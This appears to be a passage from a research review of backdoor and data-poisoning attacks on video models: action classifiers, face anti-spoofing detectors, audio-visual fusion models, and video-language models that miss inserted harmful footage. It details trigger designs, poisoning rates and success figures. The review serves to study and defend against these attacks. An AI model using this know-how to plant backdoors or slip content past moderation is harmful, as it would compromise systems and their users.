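| Trigger | UCF-101, 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames | Kinetics-Sounds, 1 frame | 8 frames | 16 frames | 32 frames |
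|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Blended image | 65.2 | 96.3 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 49.1 | 92.0 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Stripes | 95.3 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Warping | 69.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 17.8 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 99.1 |
| Frequency change | 3.5 | 3.8 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 97.9 |

A visible patch in one frame was usually enough for the attack to work. The frequency change, which people can hardly see, had no effect on UCF-101 until it covered half the frames, and on Kinetics-Sounds it failed even then. Faint triggers therefore seem to need more repetition, at least when every frame carries the same one. Varying the frequency change from frame to frame raised its success rate from 3.8% to 96.3% when it covered eight frames on UCF-101. But varying the blended image lowered its success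 rate from 49.1% to 4.7% when it covered one frame on Kinetics-Sounds.

These counts refer to the 32 frames that the model received, not to the whole video. An attacker would have to mark 75 frames of a 300-frame video, or a quarter of it, for a random 32-frame sample to contain eight marked frames on average. They would have to mark half the video for the sample to contain 16.

Concentrating the trigger in one frame also slightly lowered clean accuracy on UCF-101, to between 92.2% and 93.2%. This may be because a mislabelled clip with 31 normal frames is hard to tell from one mislabelled by accident. Clean accuracy did not drop on Kinetics-Sounds.

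Hammoud and colleagues then varied the number of marked frames separately in training and testing. A model trained on clips with a single marked frame responded best overall across tests with 1, 8, 16 or 32 marked frames, probably because it had to learn to respond to very little evidence and extra marked frames only add to that evidence. They concluded that success depends mostly on how many frames carry the trigger at test time, which fits the difference between training and testing in the sampling example.

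Frame sampling gives mixed results as a defence. A model may become more sensitive to a trigger that appears only occasionally in its training data. But the faintest trigger failed with one frame, so this probably doesn't hold for every pattern.

### Lag, blur and compression damage

Hammoud and colleagues also tried three triggers that resemble ordinary faults: frame lag (the picture briefly falls behind), motion blur, and blocky damage from faulty compression. These faults affected only two to five frames of each clip. They used the same wrong labels and 10% poisoning rate as before. The table again gives success rates in percent.

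| Fault used as trigger | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, Kinetics-Sounds | SlowFast, UCF-101 | TSM, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 97.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Compression damage | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| Motion blur | 99.9 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

I3D's clean accuracy on UCF-101 was 92.9% with frame lag, one point below the unpoisoned model, and about 94% or slightly higher with the other two.

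A person who saw one of these clips would probably blame the camera or the connection for the fault, but could still notice that the label was wrong. A natural-looking trigger would be more useful in a clean-label attack, where a reviewer would see a slightly blurred archery video labelled "archery". Hammoud and colleagues did not test faults with correct labels. Other simple triggers failed in the 2020 clean-label experiments, so faults might not work well either.

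Faults like these are common because a video passes through many steps before a model classifies it. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by where they arise. Motion blur, noise, fog and rain arise during filming. Later steps add compression damage, because raw video is too large to transmit, and transmission errors, because connections lose or corrupt data. An error in one frame can spread to the following frames. A camera with limited bandwidth may also send fewer frames per second than the model's training videos had.

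Yi and colleagues trained models on clean videos of 200 Kinetics actions and tested them on damaged copies, with five levels of severity for each fault. I3D's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 56.5% with motion blur, 59.4% with corrupted bits and 62.9% with lost data. TimeSformer, a transformer, did better, falling from 82.2% to 70.8% with motion blur and 75.4% with lost data. Changing the frame rate lowered each model's accuracy by less than two points.

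An unpoisoned model therefore makes many mistakes on blurred video, so a user who noticed a backdoored model's errors on blurred clips could reasonably blame the blur. However, a backdoor causes the model to assign the clips to one class, while ordinary errors would usually be spread over several.

Some triggers also survive faults in the image. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested face recognition models that responded to physical triggers such as earrings. The attack success rate stayed high when the photographs were blurred, compressed or noisy, even in some cases where these changes noticeably lowered the models' accuracy.

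### When a real fault activates the backdoor

If blur is the trigger, a shaky camera could activate the backdoor with no attacker present. The model might label a badly mounted camera's footage as the target action all day. Suppose 5% of a security company's videos are blurry enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 101 equally common actions, the target class's share of predictions would rise from about 1% to about 6%.

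This would be harmful, but it would also help to expose the backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) makes the same point about speech recognition models with a backdoor that responds to one person's voice. Each time another speaker activates the backdoor, someone is more likely to notice it. These false activations were generally rare in the paper's tests, but they tended to cluster. On one model, all 22 false activations by people with the target's accent came from two speakers. False activations in video might similarly cluster around a particular camera or phone app.

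The clean accuracy figures from 2023 suggest that accidental activation was rare in that study. Some UCF-101 videos presumably contain real blur and compression damage, and clean accuracy would have dropped if these had often activated the backdoor. With motion blur as the trigger, clean accuracy was 93.97%, almost exactly the same as without poisoning.

The model may have learned to recognise the particular blur that the researchers' software produced. The training set would have encouraged this, because clips with real blur kept their correct labels. If so, the trigger looks natural to people, but the attacker still has to reproduce it fairly closely, and blur from a shaky camera might not be enough. Hammoud and colleagues tested only faults that they added themselves, so how well real faults would work is unknown.

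Dao and colleagues measure this in still images with a false positive rate, which is how often objects that merely resemble the trigger fool the model. They note that an attacker can't anticipate every lookalike. A video version could use clips with genuine blur from cameras the attacker never handled.

Developers could also weaken a blur trigger by blurring many clean clips and keeping their correct labels, so that blur no longer predicts the target class. However, Yi and colleagues found that training on noisy or damaged clips made their video models less accurate on clean videos and less robust to damage, although such training often helps image models.

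### Why the 2020 and 2023 results differ

Both studies attacked I3D on UCF-101, with the first class in the list, "apply eye makeup", as the target. A fixed patch succeeded in 1.1% of tests in the 2020 study and 99.6% in the 2023 study.

| | Image attack tested by Zhao and colleagues | Patch tested by Hammoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of altered clips | Correct | Wrong |
| Share of whole training set altered | About 0.3% | 10% |
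| Altered clips labelled as the target class | 30 | Roughly 1,000 |
| Unaltered clips of the target class | 71 | About 100 |
| Attacker | Supplies data and knows the model's design | Trains the model |
| Attack success rate | 1.1% | 99.6% |

In 2023, about ten mislabelled clips carried the label "apply eye makeup" for every genuine one. The class would have been around eleven times its normal size, which anyone who counted the clips per class would notice. An attacker who trains the model can avoid this check because the buyer receives only the finished model, but a crowd worker or uploader could hardly add that many clips unnoticed.

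The attacker's control over training probably explains little of the gap. Zhao and colleagues reported random sampling and cropping as a separate test, so their main experiments apparently ran without them, and the image attack still failed. The labels and number of poisoned clips explain the gap better. A mislabelled clip gives the network no ordinary evidence for its label, and a thousand such clips provide far more training on the trigger than 30 do.

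The effect of wrong labels is hard to separate from the effect of the number of altered clips, because nobody can alter 10% of UCF-101 for one target class and keep all the labels correct. Neither study tried the opposite test, which is to alter only 30 clips and give them wrong labels. If that attack succeeded, the labels would be the main explanation, and if it failed, the number of clips would matter more.

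The 2020 finding therefore applies to a weak trigger in a small number of correctly labelled clips, and it doesn't show that video resists image triggers in general. Zhao and colleagues' own patch worked well with 30 correctly labelled clips, so an attacker with a better trigger can succeed even when the poisoned share is small and the labels are correct. The 2023 finding doesn't show that an outsider could easily plant an image trigger.

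The 2023 result may not extend beyond classifiers either. Ordinary backdoor training barely worked on SAM 2, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model's attention stayed on the object the user had marked instead of moving to the trigger.

### Video-language models that see few frames

Newer systems can leave even larger gaps between frames. Many video-language models, which answer written questions about a video, receive only 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, however long the video is. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested what five of these models miss. The researchers altered only the test videos, not the training data, so this was neither data poisoning nor a backdoor.

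Researchers replaced four seconds of an ordinary video with violent, criminal or pornographic footage, then asked models whether the video contained such material. The answer was "no" in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Sampling 16 frames from a two-minute video leaves about eight seconds between frames, so a four-second insert can fall between two of them.

Sparse sampling can't fully explain this, though. An insert at a random position in such a video should still coincide with a sampled frame about half the time, so the models must often have received a harmful frame and still output "no". In the backdoor experiments, one frame with a patch was usually enough to trigger the backdoor because the model had been trained to respond to the patch.

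Cao and colleagues also placed the harmful footage in a corner of every frame, at a fifth of the frame's height and width. The models missed it in 71% to 99% of cases. The cause is compression inside the model rather than cropping. Many of these models merge neighbouring patches of the picture to save computation, which can reduce the number of patches to a quarter and blur small details.

This could matter for data poisoning where such models write the captions for a training set, because a caption might leave out something clearly visible in the clip. In a collection such as InternVid, where videos are cut into clips at scene changes, a full-frame insert would probably become a separate clip with its own caption, but a small picture in the corner would not cause a cut.

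Some newer systems score each frame for relevance to the user's question and keep the highest-scoring ones, instead of sampling at fixed intervals. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) found that with one such method, models missed harmful footage inserted without disguise in about 17% of cases, compared with roughly 90% for evenly spaced frames. But when they added a faint perturbation that lowered the harmful frames' scores, the average miss rate rose to between 84% and 97%, depending on the model and the selection method. Re-encoding the video at a lower resolution reduced the attack's success by 48 percentage points.

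Despite the paper's title, this attack also changes only the test video. But it shows that an uploader can influence which frames a content-based method selects, which isn't possible with a fixed schedule. If developers used such a method to prepare training clips for action recognition, a poisoner might try to raise the scores of marked frames so that the model trained on them more often. Neither study tested this.

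## Patterns spread across time

Most of the triggers described so far appear in single frames, as a patch, a texture or blur. A model that compares frames can also learn a pattern that exists only in the differences between them. A single photograph can't contain such a pattern, so video might give a poisoner more kinds of trigger to choose from.

Suppose someone makes the frames of a clip slightly brighter and darker in turn, following a slow wave. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the change in frame j is

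3 sin(2πj/16).

Suppose a trigger raises and lowers the brightness of a 32-frame clip in a sine wave, by at most three levels. In any single frame, this looks like a slight change in lighting. If a model averages the 32 frames before processing them, the trigger disappears because the bright and dark halves of the wave cancel. But a network can learn to multiply each frame's brightness by the same sine wave and add up the results. The squared sine adds up to 16 over 32 frames, so the trigger contributes 3 × 16 = 48. If ordinary brightness also varies at random by about three levels per frame, that noise typically contributes 3 × √16 = 12. The trigger is therefore four times as large as the noise over the whole clip, even though it is no larger than the noise in any one frame.

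Cropping can't remove this wave, and sampling consecutive frames preserves it if the clip is long enough. Skipping frames makes the wave appear faster. If a program keeps every second frame, a wave that repeated every 16 frames now repeats every eight. If it keeps only every sixteenth frame, the kept frames all have the same brightness change and the wave disappears.

### Brightness and colour waves in face videos

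Hammoud and colleagues knew of only one earlier backdoor study of action recognition, by Zhao and colleagues (2020). A year earlier, Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019) had attacked another kind of video classifier in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*. This classifier protects face login by detecting when someone holds up a screen playing a video of an authorised user. The attacker wants the classifier to accept the replayed video as live.

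The trigger had to survive display on a screen and recording by a second camera, possibly at an angle and in different light. A pattern within the picture could become distorted, so the researchers made the average brightness of the whole frame rise and fall over time in a sine wave. They took the idea from video watermarking, where slow brightness changes had already survived this kind of copying.

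Their detector received 12 small face images covering about a second, applied 3D convolutions to groups of three frames, and passed the results to an LSTM. The researchers added the wave to whole videos before cutting them into clips, so they didn't need to place it on the exact frames the detector would receive.

With wrong labels, altering 3% of the replayed training videos was enough for a successful attack. Faster waves generally worked better, as did a stronger wave at test time. Simulated rotation, zooming and shearing hardly affected the success rate, and contrast changes had a small effect. These were software simulations, without a real screen and camera.

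The attack was much weaker with correct labels. Bhalerao and colleagues had to alter at least 20% of the live training videos (the target class) to get a noticeable effect. Altering half of them gave the best success rate, a little over 50%.

A strong wave sometimes fooled the unpoisoned detector too, so poisoning did not cause all of the successes. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) exploits a similar sensitivity in action recognition. Its adversarial examples for I3D shift every pixel in a frame by the same amount, which changing light often does naturally, according to the paper. A study of brightness backdoors therefore needs to test the trigger on an unpoisoned model as well.

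Guo, Tondi and Barni, whose clean-label attack was described earlier, moved the wave to the blue channel because human eyes are less sensitive to blue. They considered the flicker invisible at the strength they used in training, but reported no test with viewers. The flicker also left the login system's second stage, which identifies the person, 100% accurate. An attacker needs that accuracy because a replayed video is useful only if the system still recognises the authorised user.

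The attacker had to alter a large share of the live training videos, even when choosing the ones that were hardest for a stand-in model to classify. With the same flicker strength in training and testing, the success rate was 2.2% when the attacker altered 10% of the live videos, 16.6% at 20%, 52.4% at 30% and 92.8% at 50%. On a smaller dataset with 165 live training videos, altering 30% of them gave a success rate of 40.5%, or 87.5% with a stronger flicker at test time.

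It is unclear whether the detectors in these two studies learned the wave itself. In both designs, the wave multiplies brightness by a factor that varies between 1 − 2Δ and 1, where Δ sets the wave's strength. The average factor is 1 − Δ, so a triggered video is also slightly darker or less blue than the original. A model could learn this difference without using the order of the frames. Neither study tested a constant factor of 1 − Δ for comparison.

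### Changing a video's frequencies

Li and colleagues tested a different design on many classes in a 2023 paper, published in 2024 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Any clip can be written as a sum of simple waves that vary across the picture and over time, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the clip contains. The attacker increases the amounts of some chosen waves and then rebuilds the video.

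If bₙ are the waves, rₙ their amounts in a clip v, and I the chosen set, the altered clip is

v′ = Π( Σ rₙbₙ + δ Σ bₙ ),

where the first sum covers all waves and the second only those in I. δ is the size of the increase, and Π turns the result into valid pixel values. The first sum is just the original clip, so apart from that last step, the attacker adds the same faint moving pattern to every video. This resembles blending one fixed picture over each frame, except that the pattern can change from frame to frame.

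The researchers added the pattern to 20% of the videos in each class, after reducing the videos to 32 frames, and labelled the altered videos as the target class. With 101 classes of similar size, this gives the target class about twenty mislabelled videos for every correctly labelled one.

The experiments used UCF-101, HMDB-51 and 50 randomly chosen signs from the Greek Sign Language dataset, in which each class is one sign. The table gives the percentages for clean accuracy without and with poisoning, then for attack success.

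| Model | UCF-101, clean accuracy | UCF-101, success | HMDB-51, clean accuracy | HMDB-51, success | Greek Sign Language, clean accuracy | Greek Sign Language, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 84.5 → 81.0 | 97.9 | 60.6 → 59.8 | 97.6 | 95.3 → 89.6 | 99.9 |
| R(2+1)D | 77.4 → 69.9 | 99.4 | 53.6 → 53.0 | 99.6 | 95.6 → 91.1 | 100.0 |
| S3D | 90.6 → 90.3 | 96.9 | 69.3 → 67.5 | 90.4 | 95.4 → 93.8 | 100.0 |
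| I3D | 89.0 → 87.5 | 97.3 | 66.6 → 59.0 | 85.0 | 94.2 → 92.2 | 99.5 |

Clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points on average, but R(2+1)D lost 7.5 points on UCF-101, I3D lost 7.6 on HMDB-51 and SlowFast lost 5.7 on the sign language data. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice losses of that size.

The loss in accuracy also depended on the transform. A related method, the cosine transform, lowered I3D's accuracy on HMDB-51 by only 0.9 points and raised the attack's success rate to 96.8%. But it lowered R(2+1)D's accuracy on the same dataset by 10.3 points, while the Fourier version had barely lowered it. No version was clearly best for an attacker who didn't know the victim's model.

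Triggers that spread a pattern over time succeeded about as often as most ordinary image triggers. With the SlowFast model and the UCF-101 dataset, the moving pattern succeeded in 97.9% of tests, compared with 98.6% for a white square, 99.9% for stripes and 95.3% for warping. It was meant to be harder to detect, both for viewers and for defences that examine frames separately. Triggered videos stayed close to the originals on two standard measures of picture similarity. A frequency change applied separately to each frame kept videos slightly closer to the originals, but succeeded in only 83.4% of tests.

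Li and colleagues also tested whether the trigger works when the victim's software discards some of the frames that carry it. They added the trigger to 32-frame videos and then reduced these to 16 frames. With half the frames gone, S3D still responded to the trigger in 96.4% of tests on UCF-101, and its accuracy on clean videos was 91.0%.

That test is easier than what an uploader faces, because the 32 frames had already been selected from the full video. Also, if training and test videos lose frames in the same way, the model can learn whatever remains of the trigger. With random sampling, the remaining part could differ each time.

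The attack also worked on TimeSformer, the only transformer in the study, which received eight frames per clip. According to the appendix in Li and colleagues' preprint, the Fourier trigger succeeded in 97.8% of tests on UCF-101, with a clean accuracy of 93.2%. The cosine version succeeded in 99.9%, with a clean accuracy of 92.2%. The appendix gives no accuracy for an unpoisoned TimeSformer, so the effect of poisoning on clean accuracy is unknown.

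Later backdoor research has largely turned to other video tasks. In a late 2025 overview, Zhang and colleagues list attacks on video object detection and video generation models, and their own attack was on segmentation. No later study appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' comparison on the large pretrained transformers that now lead action recognition.

### Frequency numbers that exceed the clip length

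The published paper is inconsistent about how the trigger changes over time. A Fourier transform of 32 frames has 32 time frequencies, numbered 0 to 31, but Li and colleagues report changing numbers 35 to 44. In another experiment, their ranges went up to 99.

The frequency numbers could have wrapped around, just as hour 15 is hour 3 on a 12-hour clock. Frequencies 35 to 44 would then be equivalent to 3 to 12. But the highest ranges tested would also wrap around to slow frequencies, which doesn't fit the finding that success generally fell as the frequency number rose.

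They may instead have mixed up the time axis with the height or width of the picture, both of which have 224 positions. This can't explain everything either, because in one experiment they chose 85 frequencies along each of the other two axes. One of those would then have to be the time axis, which has only 32 positions. Or they may have used a transform longer than 32 frames without mentioning it.

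The measured success rates don't depend on which explanation is right, but the speed of the pattern is uncertain, and so is the claim that it covers the whole clip. Waves of neighbouring frequencies that start in step soon drift out of step and cancel. In a standard 32-frame transform, raising ten neighbouring frequencies by the same amount would put about 90% of the added energy into the first three and last two frames.

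The wavelet version of the attack does not have this numbering problem, because the preprint's frequency numbers for it, 12 to 21, fit within 32 frames. Wavelets are short waves that each cover a small part of the video. This version succeeded in at least 97.3% of tests with every convolutional model on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. But by the preprint's formula, its changes add up to isolated brighter pixels in only five of the frames. A network could learn that pattern from a single frame, so the high success rates don't show that the network used changes over time.

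### Unintended frequencies that activate the backdoor

Li and colleagues trained models with one range of altered time frequencies and tested them with others. They found that lower frequencies also activated the backdoor in all four convolutional models, an effect they call "collateral damage". The attack's success gradually declined as the frequency rose, though it dropped quickly above frequency 50 with SlowFast and stayed high with R(2+1)D.

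The paper attributes the effect to the final step that makes pixel values valid. If the pattern would raise a pixel above 255, for example, the program sets it to 255. This flattens the top of the wave, which adds weak traces of many frequencies that the attacker didn't choose to the altered training clips. A model may also learn to associate these frequencies with the target class. Which unintended frequencies appear also depends on the transform. With the cosine transform, they were mostly in the middle of the range.

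The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models learned to recognise stripes visible in single frames. A moving wave looks like faint stripes in any one frame, and changing the wave's speed doesn't change their width or direction. The researchers changed the time frequencies but kept the same frequencies across the picture, so models that recognised the stripes would respond at many speeds. This wouldn't explain the drop in SlowFast at high frequencies, but it could explain much of the rest. Changing the stripes while keeping the speed the same would help to distinguish the two explanations.

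A backdoor that responds to many patterns gives an attacker less control and may be easier to discover. Li and colleagues suspect the same, because an image attack with similar side effects was easy to detect unless its designers added extra noise during training. They left open whether their own attack is also easy to detect.

### Differences between architectures

With 20% of the training data altered, all the models learned the trigger, so it is hard to tell from the main results which design is more vulnerable. The models differed more at lower poisoning rates on UCF-101. With 5% of the whole training set poisoned, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of tests on SlowFast and R(2+1)D. At 1%, it succeeded in about 80% of tests on R(2+1)D, while the other three convolutional models had difficulty learning the trigger.

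The main tables don't include the trigger's effect on unpoisoned models, but the failures at 1% are evidence that poisoning caused the high success rates at 20%. If the pattern alone could fool SlowFast, S3D and I3D, it should have worked at 1% too.

Li and colleagues conclude that R(2+1)D is more susceptible than the other convolutional models. Early in training, it learned the trigger before it learned the actions. They don't identify which part of its design is responsible. The separation of space and time filters is probably not the cause, because S3D separates them similarly and was harder to attack. In a test with 5% of the data altered, changing 1.2% of the picture frequencies at each chosen time frequency made the attack succeed about 80% of the time against R(2+1)D and SlowFast. S3D learned the trigger when they changed 14% of the picture frequencies.

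How well each model had learned the actions may explain the difference better than its design. R(2+1)D and SlowFast had the lowest clean accuracy on UCF-101 before poisoning, at 77.4% and 84.5%, compared with 89.0% for I3D and 90.6% for S3D. A model that recognizes the actions less accurately may rely more on an easy clue. Li and colleagues trained their convolutional models for only ten passes through the data, while Hammoud and colleagues' SlowFast, pretrained on Kinetics, reached 96.7% on the same dataset. More training might have changed how the models ranked.

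The gap was much larger in the face-video experiments. Guo and colleagues altered a random 30% of the live class and used their strongest flicker at test time. The detector that combined an image network with an LSTM accepted 4.9% of triggered replays, while I3D accepted 91.6%. Guo and colleagues suggest that backdoors may be easier to plant in 3D convolutional networks.

This could be because I3D's first layer can respond to a faint colour change between frames, while the LSTM receives summaries of the frames, which may not preserve that change.

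But the models also differed in other ways, since I3D had been pretrained on Kinetics and was trained with different settings. The strongest flicker may also have fooled an unpoisoned I3D to some extent, but the researchers didn't report how one reacted to it. Success also depended heavily on the dataset. With apparently the same LSTM design and under these conditions, it was 4.9% on the original dataset and 59.7% on the smaller set of face videos. Choosing the hardest videos instead of random ones raised success on the original dataset to 79.2%, so an LSTM doesn't offer reliable protection.

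### Testing whether time is the cause

None of these experiments shows that video models are vulnerable because they process time. The attacks could have worked because the altered clips were numerous and mislabelled, or because each frame contained a pattern the model could learn. A longer clip also gives the attacker more pixels to change, whether or not the model uses the order of the frames.

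Some evidence suggests that input size is not the main cause. S3D responded to the trigger almost as often with 16 frames as with 32, and TimeSformer needed only eight. But 20% of the data was altered, and all three success rates were above 96%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The same comparison with 1% or 5% of the data altered would be more informative.

A direct test would compare two models of the same size, only one of which can use frame order. TSM and the frame-averaging network from Lin and colleagues' 2018 experiment would be a suitable pair. Researchers could train both on the same poisoned clips at the same resolution and compare their attack success rates.

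A network that averages over frames ignores their order, but it processes each frame before averaging, so it can still detect that some are unusually dark. It might therefore learn a brightness wave trigger without using the order of the brightness changes. To rule this out, researchers could train further models on clips with the same brightness changes in a random order, different for each clip. If only TSM learned the ordered wave, and it learned the shuffled version poorly, its ability to compare frames would be the likely cause. If both networks learned both versions, the backdoor would not depend on temporal modelling.

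Without any new training, researchers could shuffle the frames of triggered test videos to check whether a model's existing backdoor depends on frame order. They could also repeat one triggered frame for the whole clip to check whether a single frame is enough to activate the backdoor. Both changes can disrupt the action itself, so researchers would also need to make them to clean videos for comparison.

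The closest published evidence comes from event cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than ordinary video frames. Riaño and colleagues created a trigger by changing only when events occurred, leaving each pixel's total number of events unchanged. Adding up the events over time would erase this trigger, so their networks must have learned it from timing. *T-Backdoor* (2026) also uses triggers based purely on timing. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on ordinary action videos.

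## Sound and optical flow as additional inputs

The attacks on action recognition described so far alter the video frames. Some models also receive a second input, usually the soundtrack or optical flow. This gives a poisoner another place to put a trigger, but an unaltered second input can also supply enough evidence to correct a mistake caused by a trigger in the frames.

A microphone records sound separately from the picture, so a patch in the corner of the frame leaves the soundtrack unchanged. Software calculates optical flow from the frames, so anyone who alters the frames may also alter the flow, although they can't choose the result freely.

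How a model combines its inputs also matters. In early fusion, one classifier receives the features of both inputs and makes a single prediction. In late fusion, a separate network scores each input, and the model adds or averages the scores.

### Triggers in the soundtrack

The crowd workers who checked Kinetics watched each excerpt without sound, so they wouldn't have heard a trigger in the soundtrack. Cropping the picture doesn't affect the sound, and a steady background tone is present in any part of the video the program samples. But the trigger wouldn't affect a system that receives silent footage, such as video from a security camera without a microphone.

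Backdoors in speech models predate the work on video soundtracks. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) lists attacks that used faint noise or tiny volume changes against keyword classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that used background noise, which can activate the backdoor during normal use, as real blur might in a video.

In 2023, Hammoud and colleagues tested two sound triggers on Kinetics-Sounds, a quiet tone and a narrow band of quiet noise. They avoided pitches outside human hearing because the usual preprocessing filters these out. They trained an image network from scratch on spectrograms, which are pictures of the pitches present at each moment. As in their visual tests, they altered 10% of the whole training set and changed the labels.

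The attack success rate was 96.4% with the tone and 96.0% with the noise. Clean accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% with the tone and 47.6% with the noise. The network learned the triggers almost perfectly, even though it could recognise only about half of the actions by sound.

### How one network can outvote another

Suppose a swimming video contains a visual trigger for "archery", and a late-fusion model averages the probabilities from a poisoned picture network and a clean sound network. The scores below are made up.

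| | Picture network (poisoned) | Sound network (clean) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network unsure: archery | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.50** |
| Sound network unsure: swimming | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Sound network confident: archery | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 |
| Sound network confident: swimming | 0.05 | 0.97 | **0.51** |

The poisoned picture network scores archery higher than swimming by a = 0.85. The clean sound network scores swimming higher than archery by b, which is 0.40 when its confidence is low and 0.96 when its confidence is high. The combined prediction is archery rather than swimming when a > b. With several clean networks, b is the sum of their leads. Since a can't exceed 1, two clean networks with leads of 0.6 each will always outweigh one poisoned network.

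That limit disappears if the program averages logits, the raw scores that a network produces before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the poisoned network gives archery 30 and swimming 2, and two clean networks each give swimming 12 and archery 1. Archery wins with a total of 32 to swimming's 26. If the program averaged probabilities instead, swimming would win by about two to one. Hammoud and colleagues combined logits in their late-fusion tests.

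Averaging logits can fail badly under attack even when the model has not been poisoned. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained models on colour frames, optical flow and sound from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. They then added an adversarial perturbation to one input at a time. Averaging the logits gave 27.6% accuracy on clean videos and 0.0% under attack, whichever input they perturbed. Early fusion fell from 30.2% to 0.0%.

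Those perturbations could push the scores as far as needed. But training limits how confident a backdoored network is, so a clean network has a better chance of correcting it.

### Early and late fusion on Kinetics-Sounds

Hammoud and colleagues combined their sound networks with video networks, some of which they had poisoned with the visual triggers described earlier. The table gives the range across triggers, in percent.

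| Poisoned input | Late fusion, clean accuracy | Late fusion, attack success | Early fusion, clean accuracy | Early fusion, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | – | 84.7 | – |
| Sound only | 81.0–81.7 | 71.0–77.9 | 83.5–83.9 | 92.2–93.7 |
| Video only | 77.3–79.8 | 63.4–75.1 | 86.1–87.5 | 98.2–99.8 |
| Both | 77.3–80.8 | 99.3–100 | 83.6–86.0 | 99.8–100 |

With late fusion, a clean network blocked roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks on the other input. The video network blocked no more than the sound network, even though it was much more accurate on its own (81.4% versus 49.2%). This may be because the sound network produced larger logits and so had more influence on the total, but the paper doesn't report their size.

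The attack worked better with early fusion, and a buyer would have had little warning of it. When only the video was poisoned, the model's accuracy on clean inputs was higher than the unpoisoned model's.

However, the researchers trained the early-fusion model in two stages. They first trained the video and sound networks separately, then trained a new classifier on the joined features from both. Each poisoned network had already learned to respond to its trigger, so the classifier only had to use that response. The main text doesn't specify whether the clips used to train the classifier also contained triggers. If none did, the result would be more worrying, because the backdoor would have passed to a classifier trained on clean data.

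The experiment therefore does not show how well a jointly trained network would learn a trigger placed in only one input. Mislabelled clips would probably be enough to teach it the trigger, since both the sound and the picture contradict the label. A clean-label attack on one input could be harder, because the unaltered input still supports the label.

Adding sound can also make an unpoisoned model easier to fool. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) found that models using both sound and picture were more accurate on clean videos. But on Kinetics-Sounds, such a model was less accurate under an adversarial attack on both inputs than a picture-only model was under an attack on the picture.

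### When the network learns from both inputs together

In *Backdooring Multimodal Learning* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues poisoned a jointly trained network that transcribes speech from the soundtrack and the speaker's lip movements, rather than recognizing actions. Their attacker supplies some or all of a company's training data and can change both the recordings and the transcripts. The attacker tries to make the network add an extra word to the transcript whenever the trigger is present.

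The visual trigger was a small white square, and the sound trigger was a short spoken phrase. The researchers altered between 0.05% and 0.5% of the whole training set, or about 23 to 229 of its 45,839 recordings. The table gives attack success rates in percent for randomly chosen recordings.

| Share altered | Trained and tested with sound trigger | Trained and tested with visual trigger | Trained and tested with both | Trained with both, tested with sound | Trained with both, tested with visual |
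|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 57.9 | 88.2 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 73.5 |
| 0.1% | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 0.3 | 65.9 |
| 0.2% | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 2.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.5% | 94.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

Sound matters more than lip movements for transcribing speech, but the network learned the visual trigger more easily than the audio one when very few recordings were poisoned. When Han and colleagues shrank the visual trigger from a square to a single pixel, the two inputs contributed about equally to the backdoor.

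Han and colleagues conclude that poisoning both inputs can work less well than poisoning one, based on differences of about 1.5 percentage points in this table. The last two columns show a much larger effect. With 0.5% of the recordings altered, a network trained on both triggers responded in 95.8% of tests when both were present, but hardly ever to either one alone. Han and colleagues suggest that one input suppresses the other. But at the highest rate, neither trigger worked alone, so the network had apparently learned to require both.

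That would be a problem for an attacker who controls only one input at test time. It would also make accidental activation less likely. The experiments on Kinetics-Sounds couldn't have revealed this effect, because each network learned its trigger separately.

Attackers can also choose which examples to alter instead of picking them at random. Han and colleagues scored each candidate by how strongly it would push a partly trained model towards the backdoor, and selected whether to alter its sound, its picture or both. With 0.1% of the recordings altered, the sound trigger alone succeeded in 90.4% of tests, compared with 36.7% for a random mixture. But when the attacker could see only a fifth of the training set, the sound trigger alone succeeded in just 5.6% of tests with scored selection, compared with 43.2% with random selection. The scored selection had favoured recordings with altered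 pictures, and the visual trigger worked in 94.9% of tests. An uploader who sees only their own videos would have even fewer recordings to choose from.

### A colour trigger in a flow network

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues tested their optimised patch on a two-stream model, with one I3D network for colour frames and another for optical flow. They added the patch to the frames and then calculated the flow from the altered frames, as a victim's software would. They altered 70% of the training videos in the target class, or about 0.7% of the whole training set. The attack success rate was 68.5% for the colour network, 15.2% for the flow network and 54.7% when the two networks' outputs were averaged.

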